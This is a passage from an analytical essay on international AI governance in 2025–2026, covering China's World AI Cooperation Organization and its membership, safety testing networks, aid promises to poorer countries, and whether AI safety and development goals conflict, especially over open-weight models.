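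Guey and colleagues rate the network's membership as the narrowest of their fifteen cases and class it as open only to states that share certain values. The network's work is broader. In one joint exercise, members tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language for which its developer had little training data, so this kind of testing protects people in poorer countries too.

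In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already renamed themselves. Testing for cyber and biological risks continued under the new names. But most members still depend on companies to let them examine a model. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

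The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but Yoshua Bengio and other scientists control the text. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China. The US had backed the first edition but not the second. China gave up little by supporting a report with no recommendations, but it would have had no reason to do so if it regarded frontier risk as a Western distraction.

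The G7 had promised to monitor whether companies follow the Hiroshima code. It settled on a questionnaire, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Companies describe how they assess risks, protect their models and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders can compare the answers and notice what a company leaves out, but they cannot tell whether the company does what it describes.

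### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The largest new body on the development side is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, but no country publicly joined for a year, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Twenty-nine countries then signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South.

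On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses the list of 37 countries in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November the total was 38.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
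| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
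| Europe and Russia | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

According to an analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to create a fair environment for developing it, to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Safety is therefore in the charter of a development organisation, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models. They include capacity building, joint research, open-source software, and coordinating members' rules and technical standards. WAICO covers only civilian AI.

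Another of WAICO's functions is to provide a platform that matches supply with demand among members. A ministry that needs software for diagnosing crop disease, for example, could use it to find a supplier. Most members have little AI industry, so many suppliers would be Chinese. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road and asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default.

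China has no veto under the voting rules that Magliveras describes. Members decide by consensus in a Council. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. Magliveras gives the minimum for 29 members as 13 votes, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20, rounded up, is 14.

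The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then start work with three members and let one of them decide. One member could decide alone only if two attended and the other abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. The broader worry is reasonable, because the first few members could set the rules of procedure and the budget before others join.

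The agreement does not set the size of the budget. The Council will assess members' dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take each member's level of development into account. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve such gifts, which must not distort the organisation's aims. A large Chinese AI company could therefore donate to WAICO while selling to its members.

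China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports a Chinese spokesman as saying that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is less clear whether a third country has followed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have mixed up the two dates.

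WAICO's members have met in Beijing for their first summit. At the summit, Iran proposed that WAICO set up an AI ethics department and asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also warned about military AI, which is outside WAICO's remit.

Guey and colleagues had scored WAICO 1 out of 5 for how much of its institutional structure was in place. It now has at least three of the five features they look for: a charter, voting rules and a defined membership. That would put it level with the network of testing institutes. A working secretariat and an approved budget would put it ahead.

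### Three predictions about its members

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that most WAICO members would be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. They also expected that countries would not have to pass a test of values or political system to join, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which has merged its work with the OECD's.

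The first prediction was right. Of the 37 members on SESEC's list, 33 are in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, not counting Russia. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. But Guey and colleagues had already seen reports of which regions China had invited countries from, so this was not difficult to predict.

India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but have not joined WAICO, even though India and the UAE had endorsed every text in the earlier comparison of thirteen states. India may be reluctant to strengthen an organisation headquartered in a rival country. Nigeria and Rwanda are also absent, and only 13 African countries have joined, compared with the 52 listed as signatories in Kigali. Most of the governments that asked for African computing power and datasets have so far not turned to WAICO for them.

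The second prediction also holds. Membership is open to every state, and Magliveras finds no entry criteria in the agreement, although the Council has to approve each application. GPAI is much more selective. According to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Existing members must also approve its admission unanimously. The expert requirement could keep out a poor country that shares GPAI's values.

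Only three of GPAI's 46 member countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are also on the WAICO list. If 37 countries had joined WAICO at random from the UN's 193 members, about nine would have been GPAI members (37 × 46 ÷ 193 ≈ 8.8). The third prediction is therefore also right.

It is not independent of the first prediction, however. Most GPAI members are rich, so an organisation of developing countries was bound to overlap very little with GPAI. A better test is whether developing countries in GPAI avoid WAICO. There are about nine of them: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Senegal. Two of the nine (22%) joined WAICO, compared with roughly a quarter of all developing countries. Nine countries are too few to settle the question, but there is no sign here that membership of a Western-led body keeps a developing country out of the Chinese one.

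Other governments evidently found joining a development organisation compatible with taking severe risk seriously, or at least with saying that they did. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Georgia signed the WAICO agreement less than four weeks after its president warned the Geneva dialogue about "existential risks".

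### Rival bodies and a divided vote

All three predictions would have come true whether WAICO's members joined for its development agenda or because of their ties to China. The membership list alone supports both explanations. Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela have political reasons to join almost anything that challenges the United States, while Kenya and Indonesia have close relations with both the United States and China.

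China has also tried to recruit from the other side. It invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the US, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China had little to lose by asking, since a refusal would make the other side look uncooperative.

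In late 2025 the US launched Pax Silica, an initiative whose official purpose is to secure the supply chains on which AI depends. The EU has joined it. Pax Silica is neither a safety body in the Bletchley sense nor a development body, and it fits the rivalry hypothesis better than the idea that rich countries build institutions only to control AI's dangers.

In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). This is the kind of vote that the two-camps hypothesis predicts. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, and it warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The full Assembly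 is due to consider it in December.

A Russian diplomat said that Western governments objected to the passages on sharing technology and promoting development. If so, this is the clearest case yet of rich countries voting against a development text. But the account comes from the sponsor, and who sponsored the text probably mattered a great deal. Russia's co-authors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. In 2024, China's resolution on capacity building had passed without a vote, with many co-sponsors from around the world. Western governments accepted that text on a similar subject, so they are unlikely to object to the subject itself. Another 42 governments abstained rather than join either side.

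### What poorer countries were promised

The promises differ enormously in size and in how definite they are.

| Promise | Amount | Who is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Programme for responsible AI in Africa, November 2023 | £80 million | The UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners |
| Africa AI Fund, Kigali, April 2025 | $60 billion | Public, private and philanthropic donors, none of them named |
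| New Delhi initiatives, February 2026 | No sum | Voluntary participants |
| China's training programme, July 2026 | 5,000 places over five years | China |
| UN fund for AI, still a proposal in July 2026 | No sum yet | Donors still to be found |

The African fund would be about 600 times the size of the British-led programme, but only the British-led programme has named donors. There appear to be no public accounts of how much any of these initiatives has spent, so promises are still the only basis for comparing them.

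China's 5,000 places amount to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight per country if spread evenly over about 130 developing countries. Their value depends on what each place offers. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, describes them as opportunities for training and seminars. A week's seminar would help an official buy AI services sensibly, but it would not give a country the engineers to build its own.

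In the same speech, Xi also promised that China would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and provide 30 countries with an AI system that warns of dangerous weather (Caixin Global, 2026). The weather system is the easiest promise to check, because observers can count how many of the 30 countries have received it.

China's partners want more than this. At the same conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, which neither training places nor a weather service would provide. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office of WAICO and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road.

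The UN has started a network for building AI capacity, and over 20 countries, including China, have joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a global fund for this work. So far, then, the UN has no more money for it than the New Delhi initiatives do.

Western-led bodies do not spend much on cooperation either. New members of GPAI pay €20,000 a year. If all 46 countries paid that amount, the total would be €920,000, barely enough to cover the salaries of a small office. Governments spend far more on their own institutes. Canada, for example, set aside C$50 million for its AI safety institute.

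The UK and Canada each funded a national testing institute and contributed to the programme in Africa. The shared-list hypothesis predicts this, and the spending is better evidence for it than signatures on both kinds of declaration, because both governments had to commit money. The amounts also suggest that safety took priority over development. The UK's initial £100 million for frontier safety was more than the budget of the whole African programme, which several donors funded.

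### One scientific panel for both agendas

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most serious attempt to combine the safety and development agendas. Its members serve three-year terms, according to Trend's *OSN vytvorilo nový poradný orgán pre umelú inteligenciu*. The panel's remit covers both risks and opportunities, so the same experts have to consider whether AI could escape human control and which countries lack computing power. Guterres called the panel's appointment "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

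The panel assesses existing research and writes an annual report for the Global Dialogue. It does not run its own tests of models or tell governments which policies to adopt, so its influence depends on whether governments use the findings.

Its preliminary 2026 report reached governments in time for the July meeting in Geneva, where the G77 cited it on unequal access and Spain's minister mentioned it before turning to growing risks. Because the report covers both safety and development, each government can quote the part it prefers. All of them also get the same evidence on the other part, which the separate safety and development bodies do not provide.

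Magliveras argues that none of the UN's AI initiatives can lead to binding rules, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The second point is slightly too strong, since Bahrain told the Geneva dialogue that it was leading early work towards a study of a treaty. He thinks that if the UN does not make rules, organisations such as WAICO will try to do so instead. But WAICO was less than two months old when he wrote, and the powers he describes are mostly about coordination.

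### Frontier policy at home

In September 2026 the US told the UN Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews. China asked for restrictions and close cooperation for the sake of safety. These positions are the reverse of what the two-camps hypothesis predicts.

American policy at home is more cautious than this position suggests. In 2026 the administration called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models before release. It had also told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The administration would need neither measure if it thought severe risk was a myth. It objects instead to other countries having a say in how it deals with the risk. This explains how the US could object to safety language in summit texts while its own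 institute kept testing models.

China's domestic documents are also more explicit about severe risk than its diplomatic ones. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are mostly about what a chatbot may say, but the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control. The framework is guidance rather than law, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies do, but it shows that Chinese officials regard these dangers as real.

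The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, thus pay more attention to severe risk at home than in the texts they promote abroad. Each has a reason to leave such risk out of those texts. The American government opposes international rules, and stressing the danger would strengthen the case for them. China wants to attract developing countries, most of which are looking for access to AI.

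On 26 September 2026 the two governments also announced a direct dialogue on AI, which The Business Times describes as a practical effort to set up "guardrails" in their technology contest. Ten weeks earlier, Xi had called for AI to stay under human control and, in an apparent reference to US policy, warned against stretching the idea of national security too far.

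## Why the emphases differ, and whether safety and development conflict

The US and China both take severe risk more seriously at home than in the texts they promote abroad, so a declaration's emphasis does not simply reflect what its sponsors fear. Researchers offer four other explanations, each of which accounts for some of the differences in emphasis: a country's position in the AI economy, US-Chinese competition for followers, the choice of forum, and ethical or political tradition. Safety and development are mostly compatible as aims, but some policies advance one and set back the other. The hardest case is the open release of very capable models.

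### Position in the AI economy

In a study for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that countries have different priorities because they have developed unevenly. Those with advanced AI industries concentrate on breakthroughs, competition and security risks, while developing countries want access, skills and local uses.

The inequality itself is clear. According to the same study, the Global North has 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Africa has less than 1%. Relative to income per person, a GPU (the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models) often costs 10 to 30 times as much in an African country as in a rich country.

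A country's position in the AI economy predicts whether it will ask for access much better than whether it will worry about safety. The G7 includes countries that build frontier models, but its leaders left severe risk out of their 2025 statement. Georgia and Eswatini have no frontier developers, yet both raised severe risk in Geneva. Position also doesn't readily explain why the African strategies' safety grades are uneven, since none of these countries builds frontier models.

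Iluobe and Selvan consider a related idea, that safety is a "luxury good" that governments pursue only after meeting basic needs. They find it incomplete, partly because disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa. Their own grades also give reason to doubt it, since Ethiopia and Rwanda rate Medium-High on safety, above the much richer South Africa and Egypt.

### Competition for followers

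*China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also wants to rewrite global norms, with support from the Global South. The US government, meanwhile, has cut its cyber diplomacy and promotes American chips and models. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) adds that China has a commercial motive, because if its regulatory standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. This would explain why both countries talk so much about access.

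Rivalry over AI would be a doubtful explanation if developing countries had made the same demands before it began, or if they declined to follow anyone. They did argue for the right to development at UNESCO in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push nor backed its proposed institutions. That changed with the WAICO signing two months later, but Kenya and Indonesia joined without giving up their Western partnerships.

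Some governments gain from not fully siding with either the United States or China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". Because neither the United States nor China can verify the other's AI capabilities or promises, these countries gain influence by delaying, aligning selectively and mediating between the two. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation of what the two powers choose to offer than of what other governments want.

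### Forum and host

Guey and colleagues come closest to explaining why emphases differ between forums. In their sample, bodies that admit only states with shared values tend to emphasise rights and safety, while bodies open to every state are more willing to put sovereignty and development first. They borrow the term "competitive regime creation" from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who use it to describe dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. GovAI suggests that rich governments might prefer small forums because similar countries agree faster and only a few countries produce the leading technology.

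The forum only partly explains a text's emphasis. It helps to explain why the UK put frontier risk first at Bletchley and talked about African languages in Geneva. But the G7's emphasis changed even though its members and forum stayed the same. It listed weapons and self-copying models as risks in 2023, left both out in 2025, and mentioned weapons again in 2026.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate because governments choose their forums. China proposed WAICO because it already wanted a body devoted to development. A forum's rules and host probably determine which of a government's concerns appear in its declarations, and have less influence on the concerns themselves.

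### Ethical and political traditions

*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviewed 150 studies and found that worries about AI differ by region. Western countries emphasise privacy, individual rights, jobs and existential risk. In Africa, colonial history contributes to a fear of depending on foreign technology, while Japanese culture treats robots more as helpers than as threats.

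Legal traditions differ too. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, note that the right to development has long had strong support in poorer countries and appears in Article 22 of the African human rights charter. Its standing has been more contested elsewhere, which is consistent with the dispute over it at UNESCO.

Some governments have changed their positions faster than ethical traditions change, which counts against tradition as the explanation for their different emphases. The US endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and refused to sign the Paris statement fifteen months later. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still entangled with geopolitical competition.

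Survey evidence also fits poorly with a simple cultural explanation. *Conditional Values* (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. The study warns against inferring public receptivity from national averages. However, it covers public opinion, and diplomats may follow different traditions from the people they represent.

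Frimpong's review cannot isolate culture either, because the regions it compares also differ in income and political system. Tradition probably most influences the terms governments use, such as "human rights" or "the right to development". Tradition and economic position together explain the lasting demand for development fairly well. Rivalry and forum better explain why the emphasis on safety rose and fell within three years.

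### The case that the priorities conflict

The simplest argument that safety and development conflict is that they compete for attention. A ministry with two AI officials cannot follow every negotiation, and each summit has room for only a few topics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the version of this argument that became popular after ChatGPT. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as increasing hype and investment and helping companies steer public debate towards the future, and that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. If both premises are true, it follows that such talk distracts from present harms.

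The paper mainly disputes the first premise. It attributes the companies' prominence to power and resources they already had, and argues that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulation now. The declarations also provide a rough test. If safety had been crowding out development, development should have gained the most emphasis when severe risk dropped out of the declarations in 2025, but the largest gain went to growth.

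A second argument is that safety rules protect incumbents. If testing a model costs $500,000, that is 0.05% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $1 million one, so the same rule barely affects a large American company and could close a small Kenyan one. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly complain that rich countries write the standards first, which raises the cost of compliance for latecomers. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, make a similar criticism of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. Those rules may suit neither the economies that import them nor the agencies that have to enforce them.

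*The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes further, arguing that for the Global South, security through scarcity amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". It says rules that take effect at a certain level of computing power hinder local innovation and make countries rent AI from the North.

Whether safety rules protect incumbents depends on the threshold at which they apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that models people can run on their own machines may fall below that threshold. A startup in Nairobi is unlikely to train a model that comes close to it. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore stronger against testing costs that fall on every developer than against rules that apply only to frontier models.

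Export controls conflict with access more directly, because chips that a country cannot buy are also unavailable to its hospitals. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions also push demand into places that nobody oversees. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its powerful R1 model in January 2025 despite the controls. Neither case proves that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have had more chips and better models without them. For most African countries, the shortage of money and electricity is a bigger obstacle than American export law.

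The conflict could grow. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, ask what would happen if developing countries came to regard highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Limits on such AI could then look like limits on growth. They draw two parallels:

- **Climate:** India and others argued that a transition away from fossil fuels would hold back their economies. The Paris Agreement says rich countries should lead with absolute cuts in emissions, and only encourages poorer ones to move in that direction.
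- **Medicines:** A trade agreement required at least 20 years of patent protection, which made HIV drugs expensive. In 2001 developing countries persuaded the World Trade Organization's members to confirm that governments could license cheaper copies.

The parallels with drugs and emissions have different implications, because emissions endanger people in other countries and a cheap copy of a drug does not. A small translation model resembles the drug in this respect, while a model that could help someone build a weapon is closer to the emissions.

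### Open-weight models, the hardest case

For many countries, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the only realistic way to have capable AI under their own control. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing power, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions offering GPUs. A government without local access to GPUs can still download a smaller model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs, without having to send its citizens' data abroad.

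The danger comes from the same features. When people use a closed model through a company's servers, the company can watch for misuse, block an account or repair a fault. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often miss the damage. This is a problem for development because adaptation is a large part of what makes open weights useful to poorer countries.

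Gomes accepts that the equalising potential and the security risks are "inseparable", but argues that closed models have a similar weakness when companies let customers retrain them. That is true, but these companies can still monitor and stop the retraining.

Restricting access to dangerous abilities may not work for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available for download within a year, unless open-weight developers withhold it. Keeping one company's weights closed would mostly provide time to prepare, which poorer countries are the least able to use.

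The conflict between safety and development is narrower than the usual debate about "open" and "closed" AI suggests. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on the Hugging Face website in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, according to Özcan and colleagues. A government could welcome the open release of small models, which can do a lot of useful work in clinics and schools, and oppose it only for the most capable few. But it would have to keep revising the threshold. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Capabilities that now require a large data centre may soon be available on a cheap server.

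Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. Gomes would build checks into chips to verify what they are running, overseen by an international body somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Both ideas are better than a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing, but they raise a new question about who has control. Under the first, an evaluator in London might decide what Malawi can download. The second could give more power to the few countries that make advanced chips. Gomes also acknowledges that older chips without the checks would remain in use.

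### The case that they fit together

A country that lacks skilled staff and computing power cannot test an AI system or respond well when one fails. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured. Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute. The paper proposes creating one, along with an early warning system and tests in more than 25 African languages. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. Training local evaluators and collecting local language data would therefore serve both safety and development.

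Harm also crosses borders, so a gap in one country's rules could endanger every country. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Abungu and colleagues describe how developers could, for example, train a dangerous model in a data centre in India, or how someone in a country with weak rules could alter an open model. They recommend that governments require data centre operators to report large training runs and check who their customers are.

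Their scenario of frontier training in India was rather speculative in 2023, and the huge investments announced around the New Delhi summit have made it more plausible. Still, Gomes gives the US about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, so rules in those two countries matter far more for frontier training than rules anywhere else. The barrel metaphor fits misuse better, since a criminal can run a downloaded model almost anywhere.

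Poorer countries also have the least protection. Segun and colleagues call the risks to African communities "no less urgent, and potentially more severe", citing *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). Their examples include altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray. These harms are serious but not global catastrophes. An engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would probably also do more damage where hospitals and backup systems are scarce, though this is an inference from other disasters.

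Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the trade-off between safety and innovation is "largely artificial". That seems right about the goals but too optimistic about budgets, because an engineer hired by a ministry to test models cannot spend the same day connecting schools to the internet. However, someone else could pay for the testing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want leading developers to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and affected countries to keep a right to supervise. Kriebitz and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a precedent, since it made all states responsible but expected more from those with greater means. Indonesia's principle of "capacity before compliance" fits this approach.

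### Is catastrophic risk still speculative?

Scholars from the Global South disagree about how much emphasis catastrophic risk deserves. Abungu, Malonza and Adan consider a global catastrophe from misaligned AI plausible and want countries such as India and Brazil to help prevent it. Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of safety but write mostly about elections, jobs and foreign control. They warn that a narrow technical focus could lead governments to neglect social and economic harm. Gomes includes biological and cyber misuse among the threats from open models but thinks that restriction without an alternative may make matters worse. South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) calls for both safeguards and innovation, under flexible rules that fit each country's needs.

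None of them dismisses the risk as a fantasy. That objection dates mainly from 2023, when critics of the Bletchley summit called such dangers remote. It was easier to defend then, because the case for frontier risk rested largely on forecasts. Abungu, Malonza and Adan asked readers to assume that a catastrophe was plausible rather than arguing the point again.

By late 2026, the objection that dangerous capabilities are only a forecast no longer holds for cyberattacks. Some AI models find software flaws so well that the US government has restricted foreign access to them. In May 2026 the Bank of England, Britain's financial regulator and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists among its sources. How likely AI is to cause a worldwide catastrophe remains a matter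 of judgement.

### Facts, priorities and who decides

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Researchers can study how much an open model helps an attacker who already has a search engine and access to closed models, whether export controls slow dangerous projects or just move them elsewhere, and whether testing costs drive small developers out of the market. The answers may change as models improve, so a government could reasonably change its position while keeping the same values.

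People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about priorities. Suppose that $10 million could either bring electricity to 200 clinics in Malawi or slightly reduce the chance of a global disaster. Malawians would get nearly all the benefit of the clinics, but only about one four-hundredth of the benefit of reducing the risk, since that is roughly their share of the world's population. A Malawian minister could therefore choose the clinics without thinking the disaster unlikely. This is a good reason for richer countries to pay for safety work in poorer ones.

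The most persistent disagreement is about who makes the rules. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Only seven countries took part in all of them, which *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) identifies as the G7 members. A government may object to a safety rule that it would have accepted if it had helped write it. Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which African countries come to rely on foreign rules as well as foreign technology.

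More seats for governments would settle only part of this. *Silicon Sovereigns* suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private power, and open-weight models are evidence for that view. As Özcan and colleagues note, one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. In most countries, companies still decide for themselves whether to release a model openly.
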